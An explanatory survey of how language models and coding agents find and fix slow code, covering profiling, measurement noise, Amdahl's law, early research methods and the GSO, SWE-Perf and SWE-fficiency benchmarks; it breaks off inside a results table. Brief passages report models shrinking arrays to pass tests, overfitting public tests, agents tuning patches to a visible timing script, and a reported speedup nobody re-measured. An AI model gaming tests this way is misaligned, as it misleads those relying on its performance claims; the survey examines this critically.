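# Language models and software performance: how well AI finds and fixes slow code

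## What makes software slow, and how speed is measured

Optimising software performance means changing a program to do the same job in less time, or with less memory, network traffic or electricity. This has always taken specialist skill and a lot of effort, because a change in one place can affect another and its benefit depends on the data and the hardware. People now hand much of this work to coding agents, which are language models that can read files, run commands and edit code in a loop until they submit a change. Agents such as OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot open very large numbers of pull requests (proposed code changes that a project's maintainers can merge or reject) on public projects. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) drew its sample of agents' performance fixes from a collection of 2.7 million agent pull requests. Judging whether such a change has made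 a program faster takes some knowledge of why programs are slow and how engineers time them.

### Common causes of slow code

Most slow code is correct but does more work than necessary, often by computing the same result repeatedly. For example, a sales report with 365 daily rows performs about 133,000 additions if it recalculates the year's total for every row, but only 365 if it calculates the total once and keeps it in memory. This technique, called caching, saves time by using more memory, as Peng, Calvo and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?*. Repeated computation was the largest category among the agents' fixes that Qi and colleagues classified, at 27%.

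A poor choice of algorithm or data structure does little harm until the data grows. Suppose a program has to find which of 1,000 customers also appear in a second list of 1,000. If it scans the second list once for each customer, it makes up to a million comparisons. If it first loads the second list into a hash table, which finds an entry in roughly one step regardless of its size, it needs about 2,000 steps. With ten customers, nobody would notice the difference. Cal.com, a scheduling application, had a function with a similar nested loop that took about 6 seconds on hundreds of date ranges. The coding agent Devin replaced the loop with a faster lookup and reported a new time of about 70 milliseconds in its pull request. Qi and colleagues note that nobody in the review thread reported re-running that measurement.

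Each query a program sends to a database takes time. *Django and the N+1 Queries Problem* (adamj.eu, 2020) gives the example of a page that lists books with their authors, built with Django, a Python framework for making websites. Django fetches the books with one query, then sends another each time the page needs an author's name. A list of 100 books therefore takes 101 queries, and fetching all the authors together would reduce the total to one or two.

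Needless memory allocation is harder to see. Each time a program creates an object, the system must find space for it and later reclaim that space. This work adds up when a program creates millions of short-lived objects. Proto.Actor, a .NET library, used to create a new random-number generator on every call to certain functions. Codex changed the code so the calls share one.

Lock contention can slow programs that do several things at once. A lock stops two threads (sequences of instructions running side by side) from changing the same data at the same time. If one thread keeps the database locked while it formats a report, the others have to wait and the processor may sit idle. The benchmarking service Bencher sped up a slow page partly by holding its database connections for less time, and partly by fetching a report's results in one call instead of in a loop.

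A program slows down gradually when it fails to release resources. A server that opens a connection for each visitor and never closes it may run well for an hour, then slow down as unused connections pile up, and eventually refuse new visitors, so a ten-second test will miss the problem.

### Finding the part that matters

To find these faults, engineers usually start by choosing a workload, the specific input or script whose running time they will measure, rather than by reading the program from top to bottom. The developers of SQLite, a widely used database engine, have long used a test program that runs about 30,000 database statements. They mean it to resemble typical use, and they revise it as their idea of typical use changes.

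Next, engineers run the workload under a profiler, a tool that records where a running program spends its time. A sampling profiler, such as the one in Python's *profiling.sampling* module, takes a snapshot of the call stack (the list of functions currently in progress) at regular intervals. If the program is inside the same function in 800 of 1,000 snapshots, that function takes roughly 80% of the time. Sampling barely slows the program. A tracing profiler records every call. According to the documentation for Python's *profiling* tools, tracing suits functions that finish within microseconds, which snapshots can miss, and lets an engineer confirm that a change reduced the number of calls.

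The bottleneck is the place where most of the time goes. The engineer changes it, runs the same workload again, and checks that the program still gives the same results. The check also matters for timing, because an incorrect program can look fast by skipping part of the work. *How to benchmark* (Scherer, 2026), a guide for researchers, warns of this, but it mainly criticizes the habit of measuring once, thinking of a plausible explanation and stopping. Someone who believes that a new version is faster because of one rewritten function should profile both versions and see whether that function accounts for most of the difference. If it accounts for only a little, most of the difference has another cause. A speedup far larger than the change ought to produce is also a reason to look for a mistake.

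The attention to bottlenecks comes from a piece of arithmetic known as Amdahl's law, after the computer scientist Gene Amdahl, who presented the argument in 1967. Speedup here means old running time divided by new running time, so 2× means half the time. Take a program that runs for 10 seconds and spends 8 of them in one function. Making that function 4× faster cuts its share to 2 seconds, but the other 2 seconds remain, so the whole run takes 4 seconds and the total speedup is 2.5×. In general, if a part takes a fraction p of the time and becomes s times faster, then

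total speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

With p = 0.8 and s = 4, this gives 1 / (0.2 + 0.2) = 2.5. Even if the function took no time, the total speedup would be only 5×. Eliminating a function that takes 5% of the time would give a speedup of about 1.05×. Each change also shifts the fractions. In the 10-second program, the improved function and the rest of the code now take 2 seconds each, so a second round of work should start with a new profile.

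### What to measure

Wall-clock time is the time that passes between a program's start and finish, including any waiting, and it is what a user experiences. CPU time counts only the time the processor spends working on the program, so a page that waits two seconds for a database can have a long wall-clock time but very little CPU time. Splitting a calculation across four processor cores reduces wall-clock time, while CPU time stays level or rises. Engineers track memory separately, by the amount a program occupies or the number of allocations it makes.

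Running times vary across a service's many users, so companies often report a percentile. The 75th percentile is the time within which three quarters of measurements fall; the rest take longer. *How we made claude.ai 3x faster in two weeks* (Wang, Attard and G., 2026) uses this measure for a project in which Anthropic's agent, Claude, worked on the company's website and desktop app. At the 75th percentile, the wait before a user could type on a freshly loaded page fell from 3.1 seconds to 0.55.

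They also reported a geometric mean of 3.1× for thirteen separate speedups (the thirteenth root of their product). The ordinary average is higher, about 4.1×, mostly because one of the speedups was 19×. The geometric mean is the usual choice for ratios. If one task becomes twice as fast and another twice as slow, the geometric mean is 1×, whereas the ordinary average of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25×, which would look like a gain.

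Clock times are imprecise for measuring small changes, so some engineers count the instructions a program executes instead. Cachegrind, a tool in the Valgrind suite, does this by running the program on a simulated processor. SQLite's developers find that Cachegrind's results repeat to seven or more digits, while wall-clock times are "scarcely repeatable beyond one significant digit". That precision lets them detect an improvement of 0.05%. Such improvements have accumulated, and by 2025 SQLite needed about 29% of the processor cycles it had needed in 2008 for the same standard workload.

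The Anthropic project also moved away from wall-clock timing. Attard asked Claude for alternatives, and Claude proposed running pure JavaScript code once under Valgrind and comparing the instruction count with a stored figure. That count is not available for code inside the Chromium browser, so Claude suggested measuring other quantities there that do not vary with conditions on the machine, such as how many times an interaction makes the page redraw its components or recalculate its layout.

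Instruction counts miss some of what makes software slow. An instruction that fetches data from main memory takes many times as long as one whose data is already in the processor's cache, but both add one to the count. Time spent waiting for a disk, a network or a lock barely affects it. *CI for performance*, a guide to benchmarking on noisy cloud machines with Cachegrind, explicitly covers only programs whose speed does not depend on something like disk access. Counts also depend on the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. SQLite's long-running graph ends in early 2025 because its developers retired the machine with the old compiler, and numbers from a newer one would not be comparable.

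### Why identical code gives different times

Scherer timed a sorting program ten times and got an average of 641 milliseconds, with a typical deviation of 30. The next ten runs of the same program averaged 609 milliseconds. Scherer was on a train with the laptop unplugged, which may explain some of the difference, but smaller variations appear everywhere. The operating system pauses one program to run another, the processor's cache holds different data each time, and chips slow down when they get hot. Rented cloud machines can vary much more. In a 2019 study summarised by Qi and colleagues, Laaber and colleagues measured variation between 0.03% and more than 100% of the average time, depending on the test and the type of machine. They could detect a 10% slowdown only by running the old and new versions on the same machine in random order.

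Repeating a measurement averages out noise of this kind, but not a bias that stays the same on every run. Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009) showed how large such a bias can be in *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!* They ran a trivial C program and changed only the size of an environment variable, a piece of text that the operating system passes to every program and that this one never used. The running time often changed by about 33%, and once by almost 300%. The text sits in memory ahead of the program's working area, so lengthening it shifts that area, and the hardware runs the program faster with the area in some positions than in others.

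Their other experiment is closer to what an optimiser does. They tested whether a compiler setting called O3 produces faster programs than a milder one called O2. They built one test program 33 times, changing only the order in which its pieces were joined. Depending on the order, O3's speedup over O2 ranged from 0.92× (a slowdown) to 1.10×. Each result was reproducible, so an engineer who built the program once and ran it a thousand times would have been confident in an answer that another build could contradict. The researchers recommend measuring under many randomly varied set-ups and summarising the whole spread of results.

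Differences between processors also make speed harder to measure. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) audited three benchmarks for agents and found that each included expert fixes that ran slower than the original code in at least one replay on another machine.

### Repeated runs and significance tests

A single run of each version is weak evidence of which is faster, so researchers usually run both the old and new code many times and apply a significance test to the two sets of times. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one measured if the two versions were equally fast. Researchers conventionally accept a difference as real when p is below 0.05.

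Le, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs*, examined what happens when people skip this step. They took 1,538 short Python tasks from four popular benchmarks, each with an ordinary solution and one the benchmark presented as faster. Two of the benchmarks had timed each program only once. Le and colleagues ran every program 30 times and used the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks the times from both versions together to check whether one version tends to be faster. Only 94 of the 1,538 "faster" solutions were significantly faster. One of the others just reordered some conditions, which should have no real effect on speed, and its p-value was 0.18.

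Le and colleagues read 308 of the remaining solutions and found that 99 had no meaningful performance change, while 209 had a plausible improvement that the benchmark's inputs were too small to reveal. An algorithm that takes n² steps is much faster than one that takes n³ on large inputs, but when n is 4 both finish within microseconds. When the researchers had language models write heavier tests, about a quarter of the previously indistinguishable solutions were significantly faster.

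A statistically significant difference can also be too small to matter. When Qi and colleagues re-ran merged fixes by agents, they required a gain of at least 5% as well as a p-value below 0.05. They ran each version 12 times, repeating the order old, new, new, old, so that a machine gradually warming up or slowing down would affect both about equally.

### What a coding agent does when asked to optimise

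A coding agent is a language model plus the software around it, often called a scaffold or harness. This software gives the model its tools and sets limits on time or cost. The user typically specifies a codebase and a slow operation. The model asks to see files, and the software returns their contents as text. The model may then run a profiler or write a small timing script, edit the code, run the project's tests, read any failures and edit again. It finishes by submitting its change, often as a pull request with a description of the expected gain.

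A model can go through that loop without measuring anything. Peng and colleagues sort the evidence that accompanies performance changes into benchmark results, profiler output and reasoning from the code alone, and an agent can write persuasive reasoning without running the program. How much it measures depends partly on the people who set it up. In the Anthropic project, Claude found bottlenecks, built benchmarks and checked each release for slowdowns, while the engineers set the goals, decided on trade-offs and approved every change.

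## Early methods: learning to speed up short programs

Research on optimising code with language models began with pieces of code small enough to fit in a single prompt. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers mainly either trained models on examples of people making code faster, or ran a model's code, measured it and gave the measurements back to the model. The models in those experiments, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now several generations old, so their scores are out of date. Today's coding agents still run, measure and revise code in a loop.

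### Training on slow and fast versions

When programmers optimise code, the project's history records the code before and after each commit (a saved change), often with a message giving the reason. For *DeepPERF*, Garg, Moghaddam and colleagues (2022) collected the histories of about 45,000 projects in C#, Microsoft's main programming language, and picked out 535,000 commits whose messages contained phrases such as "performance" or "reduce allocation". They trained a model first on C# changes of every kind and then on these commits. Given one function and some of the code around it, the model learned to write the developer's new version.

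Two performance experts compared the model's suggestions with 132 real fixes and found a suggestion that made the same optimisation for 53% of them. That figure is generous, because the researchers had searched the model's 500 most likely suggestions for the closest match. The model's first choice matched in only 8% of cases.

The same team tried the model on 50 projects it had not seen, asking for 100 suggestions on each of 201 functions. Only 44% of the suggestions passed the projects' own tests. Some suggestions improved the measured time or memory use of 41 functions, typically by 10–15%, and an expert confirmed a correct improvement for 28. For the other 13, the suggestions looked faster and passed the tests but were wrong. The researchers sent the projects 19 pull requests, and the owners had approved 11 by the time the paper came out.

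*Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* (Shypula, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) introduced PIE, a dataset in which every example was timed, because a commit message that mentions performance does not prove that the new code is faster. The examples are C++ programs from programming competitions, where people often submit a correct solution and later a faster one. Each pair contains two correct submissions by the same person to the same problem, the later of which took at least 10% less time. In one pair, the slow program adds the numbers from 1 to N in a loop, and the fast one calculates N(N+1)/2. The training set had 77,967 pairs from 1,474 problems, and the test set had 978 pairs from 41 other problems.

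Timing that many programs on an ordinary machine would have filled the dataset with false speedups caused by measurement noise. When the researchers timed 500 programs against exact copies of themselves, the average "speedup" was 1.12×, and the top 5% of pairs showed 1.91×. A model trained on such pairs would learn edits that do nothing. The researchers instead used gem5, a simulator that models a processor in enough detail to estimate running time. A program with no randomness takes the same simulated time on every run, so any difference between two versions comes from the code. The simulator is slow, and the researchers needed 42.8 million simulations, so they left out tests that took more than two minutes. Their speedups strictly apply only to the one Intel design they simulated.

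They then compared several ways of using the pairs. The simplest was to put a few similar slow and fast examples into the prompt. The others fine-tuned an existing model, meaning they trained it further. One variant tagged each training example from 1 to 10 by how close the fast program came to the best known solution, and the researchers asked for a 10 at test time. Another added 1,485 pairs that GPT-3.5 had helped generate. A program that was wrong or slower than the original counted as a 1× speedup.

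| Method | Speedup, one attempt | Correct, one attempt | Speedup, best of eight | Correct, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human programmer's faster version | 3.66× | 100% | – | – |
| GPT-3.5, told to reason first | 1.25× | 66% | 1.60× | 92% |
| GPT-4, with similar pairs in the prompt | 2.53× | 79% | 3.93× | 96% |
| CodeLlama 13B, fine-tuned with speed tags | 2.95× | 39% | 5.65× | 71% |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned with extra pairs | 3.02× | 62% | 6.86× | 95% |

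The best result, 6.86×, is well above the average human's, but it depends on generating eight programs and keeping the fastest one that passes the tests. On a single attempt, the same model broke nearly four programs in ten. Someone without PIE's tests (a median of 104 per problem in the test set) could not tell which programs were correct. The speedups are also arithmetic means, so a few very large ones can raise them.

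Pushing a model towards speed made its programs less likely to be correct. With the tags, CodeLlama 13B's speedup on one attempt rose from 1.52× to 2.95×, but the share of programs it got right fell from 55% to 39%.

Shypula and colleagues read 120 of the best model's edits to see what made the programs faster. About a third changed the algorithm, and a quarter replaced slow ways of reading and printing data with faster ones, which matters a lot in competition programs but less elsewhere. In ten cases, the model only reduced the size of an array, which makes the program faster on the tests but may cause it to fail on a larger input.

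### Feeding measurements back to the model

The second approach needs no training. *EffiLearner* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) works in rounds. In one example, the task was to find the only number in a list that appears once, when every other number appears twice. The model's first program went through the numbers and counted how often each one occurred in the whole list. The answer was right, so EffiLearner ran the program on sample tests under a line profiler, which records the time and memory that each line uses. The run took 31 milliseconds, almost 99% of it on the counting line.

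EffiLearner then put the task, the program and the profile into a new prompt and asked for a more efficient version. The model wrote one that combines all the numbers with exclusive-or, which cancels out pairs of equal numbers and leaves only the single number. This version took 0.11 milliseconds. If a new version passes the sample tests, it replaces the old one and the next round starts with a new profile.

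Most gains were smaller. Over five rounds, the average running time of GPT-3.5's solutions fell by 22%, with 8% coming in the first round, and GPT-4's fell by about 10%. The best-known figure, an 87% reduction for the open model StarCoder2-15B, is based on about four programs. The comparison included only problems that a model solved both before and after optimisation, and StarCoder2-15B solved 0.4% of the 1,000 problems afterwards.

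The profile itself made a clear difference. When CodeLlama-70B was only asked to make its code more efficient, the average running time rose by 52%. With the profile, it fell by 10%. GPT-3.5 cut running time by 11% without a profile and by 22% with one.

Correctness fell slightly for most models, by up to half a percentage point, because the sample tests missed some cases that the final tests covered. The researchers considered this loss acceptable. For CodeLlama-70B, though, the share of problems solved fell from 7.8% to 7.4%, which means about one working solution in twenty stopped working.

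*PerfCodeGen* (Peng, Gotmare and colleagues, 2024) gives the model a simpler measurement. It first repairs programs that fail a test, then asks the model to speed up the correct ones. It runs each test 12 times, discards the fastest and slowest times, and averages the rest. It then shows the model the test that took longest and asks for one more attempt. If the new program is wrong, the system returns to an earlier correct one.

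With eight attempts per problem on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, this raised the share of problems on which GPT-4 beat the reference solution by at least 10% from 39% to 47%. On APPS, which has harder problems and often dozens of reference solutions to beat, the share rose from 1.1% to 2.0%. In a comparison using GPT-3.5 on HumanEval, asking the model to optimise its code raised the share from 16% to 19%, and adding the measurement, by showing it the slowest test, raised it to 22%. That last gain is about five of HumanEval's 164 exercises.

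*Search-Based LLMs for Code Optimization* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes SBLLM, a system that works on several candidate programs at a time instead of one. It starts with a handful of attempts and times them on a few public tests. It keeps three, preferring correct and fast programs that differ in more than their variable names. It then searches PIE's training pairs for two past optimisations: one similar to what the candidates already do, to help correct their mistakes, and one that takes a different approach. The model receives all of this, combines the ideas and writes a new program. The process runs for up to four rounds.

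SBLLM's gain over ordinary prompting was uneven. With ChatGPT on Python programs, its first answer was a real improvement in 35% of cases, against 28% when Gao and colleagues asked the model to reason step by step. When each method could submit five answers, the rates were nearly equal (38.4% against 38.3%). The headline efficiency improvement of up to 209.59% means, by the researchers' formula, that programs ran up to about 2.1× as fast. On C++, SBLLM's results stopped improving after the fourth round, and the researchers suspected that further rounds fitted the program to the public tests.

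### How models compared with good programmers

PIE and SBLLM measured speedups over slow programs that people had written, and EffiLearner measured them mainly over the model's own first draft. *EffiBench* (Huang, Qing and colleagues, 2024) compared 42 models' solutions with top-rated human solutions to 1,000 problems from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. GPT-4's correct solutions took 3.12 times as long as the human ones on average, and almost 14 times as long in the worst case. The researchers suspected that models learn mediocre solutions because excellent ones are rare in their training data.

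The ratio is hard to compare between models because it covers only the problems each model solves. A weak model solves the easy ones, where an efficient answer is also easy to find, so its ratio looks good. The ratio also depends on the set-up. In the EffiLearner experiments on the same benchmark, GPT-4's first drafts took 2.19 times as long as the reference solutions.

The comparison also depends on which human solutions are used. Qi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Coignion and colleagues in which models' solutions were faster than most of those people had submitted to LeetCode. The two findings are compatible, since a program can be faster than the typical submission and still much slower than the best.

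Waghjale and colleagues studied code revision with ECCO, another benchmark from 2024. According to Qi and colleagues' summary, asking models to refine their code made it moderately more efficient but less often correct. EffiLearner's losses and PIE's speed tags suggest the same trade-off.

### Work on short programs in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have recently tried to train models to balance speed and correctness through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and receives a reward for good ones. The reward must depend on correctness as well as speed, because the fastest program is often one that immediately returns a wrong answer. *RLPF* (reinforcement learning from performance feedback, 2026) gives a speed reward only to correct programs and scales it separately for each task, which should keep a few tasks with huge possible speedups from dominating. A program that fails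 gets feedback based on the stage at which it failed. Other researchers have rewarded models for the measured results of GPU code.

Three papers from 2025 build on older ideas. *FasterPy* retrieves past optimisations to guide the model, as SBLLM did. *PerfCoder* fine-tunes models to make optimisations that a person can interpret, and *EffiBench-X* extends the LeetCode-style comparison to six programming languages.

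Some of this work also found faults in the earlier tests. *ECO* (2025) reports that some problems appear far more often than others in PIE's test set, and uses a balanced subset of 255 slow programs instead. *Green Code or Costly Code?* (Emami, Weigell and colleagues, 2026) found faulty tests in 122 of EffiBench's 1,000 problems. Some tests expected the wrong answer, and others accepted only one order when any order was correct. GPT-3.5 had written the programs that generated those tests.

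After repairing them, Emami and colleagues ran EffiLearner with 11 newer open models, each in four configurations, and measured energy instead of running time. In 38 of the 44 combinations, the optimised code used 6% to 638% more energy than the human reference. In the other six, a program would have to run a median of about 210,000 times to save as much energy as the model had used to optimise it. The references are top-rated solutions, and the models were small enough to run on two graphics cards, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026. It does show that a model can improve its own code over several rounds and still produce a program that uses more energy than a good programmer's.

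### Why short programs say little about real software

A model optimising a competition program rarely has to search for the slow part, because it is usually most of the program. EffiBench's reference solutions average 14.6 lines. Someone optimising a real application first has to find the function that matters among thousands. By Amdahl's law, even a 7× speedup of a function that takes little of the total running time may make no difference that a user would notice. Garg and colleagues' early trial on real C# projects also avoided this search, by choosing functions that the projects' own benchmarks already ran.

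Competition problems also come with a precise statement, and many have a textbook answer. EffiBench selected problems tagged with standard algorithms. A model that recognises the problem can replace the whole program, as with the formula for adding the numbers from 1 to N. Real code, however, depends on other code. In the C# trial, 39% of the suggestions did not compile, often because the model used functions or classes without knowing whether they existed.

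The other big difference between PIE and ordinary projects is their tests. Each PIE problem has around a hundred tests, all for one small program, and even these did not catch the shrunken arrays. In an ordinary project, few tests may run the function that changed, and some behaviour that users rely on may have no test at all. Because of such gaps, wrong suggestions for 13 C# functions passed their projects' tests.

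The changes are also larger. *PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 102 tasks from large Python projects in which the median expert fix changes 140 lines, almost ten times the length of a complete EffiBench solution. In 59% of the tasks, the expert also edited code in another language, such as C.

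## How benchmarks test optimisation in real codebases

Since 2025, researchers have tested coding agents on whole software projects, where an agent usually has to find the slow code as well as fix it. They build the benchmarks from optimisations that human developers have already made. *GSO* (Global Software Optimization; Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) contains 102 such tasks, *SWE-Perf* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains 140, and *SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) contains 498. Although the three benchmarks are built in a similar way, an agent that does well on one can do badly on another, partly because they turn running times into scores differently.

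### Turning an old optimisation into a task

One task in the GSO benchmark comes from NumPy, Python's main library for numerical work, where a developer sped up a function that replaces text in large arrays of strings. To build a task like this, researchers take the code from just before the change and package it in a container, which fixes the version of every component so that the project builds the same way each time. They add a workload that the developer's change speeds up. The change becomes the reference patch, the expert optimisation that serves as the target, and the agent never sees it.

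One GSO workload for string replacement downloads the text of *Pride and Prejudice*, adds 1,000 random strings and shuffles them together. It then times three rounds of replacement, such as turning "the" into "THE". Afterwards it compares only the size of the output and its first five strings with a stored result, so a patch that garbled the sixth string would pass this test.

When the agent submits a patch, the researchers apply it to the old code, run the correctness tests and time the workload. They compare the result with what the reference patch achieves on the same machine.

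This method guarantees that every task has a solution, and it sets a target that a developer has already reached. Shetty and colleagues also argue that a timing script specifies the goal more precisely than the bug reports used in most coding benchmarks. However, the answers are public, so a model may have read the reference patch during training. Shetty and colleagues considered this a small risk because a patch that clearly beats the expert's cannot be a mere copy, and because scores were very low, though the second reason holds only while scores stay low.

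### Choosing which changes to use

Most changes to a project have nothing to do with speed, so researchers mainly have to filter for the ones that do. For GSO, they used a language model and some simple rules to pick out commits that looked like optimisations. A language model then wrote performance tests for each commit, and the researchers ran them on the code before and after the change. They kept a commit if several tests showed a significant speedup and the outputs matched. Showing the model the commit's context, such as the affected files and related discussion, raised the share of commits that passed these checks from 32.5% to 43.3%.

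The team then reviewed the candidates by hand and threw out tasks with weak tests, as well as tasks where a trivial trick such as caching was enough to match the expert. The remaining 102 tasks include 36 from NumPy and 34 from pandas, a data-analysis library. The other 32 come from eight more codebases, including the image library Pillow, the web framework Tornado and llama.cpp, a program for running language models. Deng and colleagues counted a median of 140 changed lines in these tasks, and about 60% of the patches involved languages other than Python. Shetty and colleagues, who leave out test files, put the median at 108 lines. The median in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark of bug fixes, is 6 lines.

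He and colleagues started from 102,241 pull requests and timed the projects' existing unit tests (short correctness tests of individual parts) before and after each promising change. They kept a change as a task only if it made some tests reliably faster, by more than 5%, over 20 repetitions. That left 140 tasks from nine projects.

For SWE-fficiency, Ma and colleagues filtered in five stages:

1. They collected 96,457 merged pull requests from nine Python libraries for science and data analysis, including NumPy, pandas and scikit-learn.
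2. They searched for words such as "speedup" and "faster", and dropped any pull request that changed a test. This left 9,257. They also dropped edits that touched only comments or documentation.
3. They ran each project's tests and kept a change only if at least one existing test exercised the edited code. This left 1,041.
4. They wrote a workload for each remaining change by hand, if possible from the timing script that the developer had posted. This took about 200 hours.
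5. They ran every workload before and after the change, and kept the 498 where the time saved was more than twice the standard deviation of the new running times.

SWE-fficiency drops changes that touch tests because new tests usually mean new behaviour, which an optimisation should not add. SWE-bench, the original bug-fixing benchmark, requires new tests, so the two benchmarks' tasks cannot overlap.

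The handwritten workloads seem to have been worth the effort. When Ma and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write workloads instead, 47% of them showed no significant speedup from the expert's patch. GSO avoids this problem by discarding generated tests that show no gain, but loses many candidate tasks as a result.

All of these projects are libraries or similar tools, and most serve scientists and data analysts. The projects probably contain few of the repeated database queries and badly managed locks that slow down many ordinary applications.

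### What the agent sees and how researchers check its patch

A GSO agent receives the old code, the commands for building it and one performance test. Its instructions are to keep the project functionally equivalent and not to tailor its changes to the inputs in that test. The researchers then score the patch on hidden tests that use the same function in other ways, so a fix that helps only the visible test should fail.

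SWE-fficiency has no hidden workloads, as Deng and colleagues point out, so the agent sees the script that will later time its patch. In one task, the script stacks 10,000 arrays using Dask, a library for parallel computing, and then selects each array in turn. It times only the selection. Ma and colleagues defend this design by arguing that developers often optimise for one kind of input. The maintainers of pandas, for example, accepted a change that slowed down short tables to fix a problem with long ones. That is a fair point about real practice, but the design also gives an agent more room to tune a patch to the script.

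SWE-Perf gives a model the code and the names of the functions to speed up, but withholds the tests in case the model strips a function down to the parts they use. Each task has two versions. In the file-level version, a model receives the functions that the expert changed, along with the files containing them, and answers once. In the repository-level version, an agent receives the functions that the tests call and can explore and edit the whole project. The code that needs changing may be several calls below those functions.

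The benchmarks also differ in how thoroughly they check correctness. SWE-Perf uses the same unit tests for correctness and timing, about eight per task on average. GSO compares outputs inside its generated tests. SWE-fficiency runs every existing test that exercises the code the expert changed, a median of 7,723 per task, and the agent has to work out which tests matter, as a developer would. SWE-fficiency is therefore the strictest about preserving existing behaviour, while GSO does more to check that a speedup carries over to other inputs.

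| | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 102 from 10 codebases | 140 from 9 | 498 from 9 |
| What the agent sees | Code and one performance test | Code and names of functions to speed up | Code and the workload |
| What measures speed | Hidden performance tests | Existing unit tests | The workload the agent saw |
| What checks correctness | Output comparisons in the performance tests | The same unit tests | Existing tests covering the expert's edits |
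| Median cut in running time from the expert's patch | 54% (about 2.2×) | 0.03% | 56% (about 2.3×) |

The last row comes from the replay on four types of cloud machine in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*. On SWE-Perf, the typical expert gain nearly disappeared, although He and colleagues had required a gain of more than 5% on their own machine. SWE-Perf's unit tests run for 0.28 seconds on average and are meant to check correctness, so many of them barely run the code that the expert improved.

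Experts' speedups are similar in size in GSO and SWE-fficiency, but the SWE-fficiency patches are much smaller. Deng and colleagues sampled 100 SWE-fficiency tasks at random and found that the median patch was 20 lines long and that only 12% of the patches touched a language other than Python.

### From running times to a score

Ma and colleagues compare an agent with the expert by the speedup ratio (SR), which is the agent's speedup divided by the expert's. If the expert made a workload 5× faster and the agent made it 1.2× faster, the ratio is 1.2 / 5 = 0.24. A ratio of 1 means the agent matched the expert.

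GSO makes a similar comparison, but scores each task as solved or unsolved. An agent solves a task if its patch passes the correctness checks and reaches at least 95% of the expert's speedup. Opt@K is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in K attempts, so Opt@1 allows one attempt and Opt@10 allows ten. Raw speedups varied a lot across the three machines that Shetty and colleagues used, but Opt@K scores did not, because the expert's patch runs on the same machine as the agent's.

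Each GSO task has several tests, and Shetty and colleagues combine them with the harmonic mean:

harmonic mean = n / (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/rₙ)

The harmonic mean was chosen over the more common geometric mean because the geometric mean can let a large speedup on one test hide a slowdown on another. Suppose a patch makes one test 1,000× faster and another ten times slower (0.1×). The geometric mean is 10×, which suggests a large overall speedup. The harmonic mean is 2 / (0.001 + 10), or about 0.2×, because the slowdown dominates.

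SWE-fficiency also uses the harmonic mean to combine speedup ratios across tasks, so one very low ratio can pull the final score close to zero. Suppose an agent's patches for three tasks are all correct and have speedup ratios of 1, 1 and 0.01. The GSO rule counts two of the three tasks as solved, for a score of 67%. The harmonic mean is 3 / (1 + 1 + 100), or about 0.03. A ratio of 0.01 is plausible, since an agent gets it when the expert found a 100× speedup and the agent found none. The harmonic mean can also give the higher score. An agent with a ratio of 0.9 on all three tasks scores 0.9 under the harmonic mean and 0% under the GSO rule.

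Expert speedups in SWE-fficiency run as high as about 249,000×. An agent that left the code unchanged on the task with the largest speedup would have a ratio of 0.000004, which would pull its score on the whole benchmark close to zero. The current rule reduces this effect by counting any ratio below 0.001 as 0.001. Even so, an agent that matched the expert on 497 tasks and hit this floor on one would score 498 / (497 + 1,000), or about 0.33.

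The rule penalises broken code lightly. A patch that fails a correctness test gets the same ratio as making no change, which is 1 divided by the expert's speedup. If the expert's speedup was 1.25×, a broken patch scores 0.8, compared with zero under the GSO rule.

Ma and colleagues rejected a simple percentage of solved tasks because they expected it to be near 0% at first and near 100% later, which would make systems hard to tell apart. A ratio can also go above 1, so it can still measure improvement after agents match the experts.

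SWE-Perf (He et al.) estimates the smallest gain that the timings reliably support. Suppose the old code takes about 100 milliseconds and the new code about 80. SWE-Perf reduces the old times by 1%, then 2%, and so on, testing at each step whether the new times are still significantly lower. If the difference stops being significant after 17%, the gain is 17%. An agent's score is its average gain over all tasks, with failed patches counted as zero. This estimate is cautious, but it doesn't adjust for how much improvement was possible on each task.

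### The first results

Shetty and colleagues published GSO's first scores in May 2025. They ran six models in OpenHands, an open-source agent program, with a limit of three hours per task. With one attempt per task, the best model, Claude 4.0, solved fewer than 5% of the tasks, and GPT-4o solved none. About 70% of Claude 4.0's patches passed the correctness checks, but most of those left the code much slower than the expert's patch did. With ten attempts per task, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 15%.

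Agents sometimes found a better solution than the expert. In one Pillow task, the old code counted the frames in a TIFF image file by loading them one by one. According to the Shetty and colleagues project page, o4-mini wrote code that jumps from frame to frame and reads only a few bytes of each, making the count about 4.2× faster. The expert had only added a simple check.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also lists the benchmark's scores on its *GSO* page. It copies them from the official leaderboard, so they are not an independent measurement.

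The first SWE-Perf results came out in July 2025. The experts' patches had an average gain of 10.85%, while the best system, OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 2.26%. The same model scored 0.41% in Agentless, a program that takes a model through a fixed series of steps. In the file-level version of the benchmark, ten models scored between 0.41% and 1.76%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 1.24% there, less than with OpenHands, even though it was shown exactly which functions the expert changed. Being able to run and revise code seems to have helped more than knowing which functions to change.

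On SWE-fficiency, the best score in the first version of the paper was GPT-5's 0.150×. A later version, for a 2026 conference, added newer models, and Claude Opus 4.5 took the lead with 0.225×. It would be easy to read that as "agents achieve less than a quarter of an expert's speedup", but the details look quite different:

| Model | Speedup ratio | Fails tests | Slower than the old code | Faster than the old code, slower than the expert's | Faster than the expert's |
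|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.225× | 9% | 1% | 47% | 43% |
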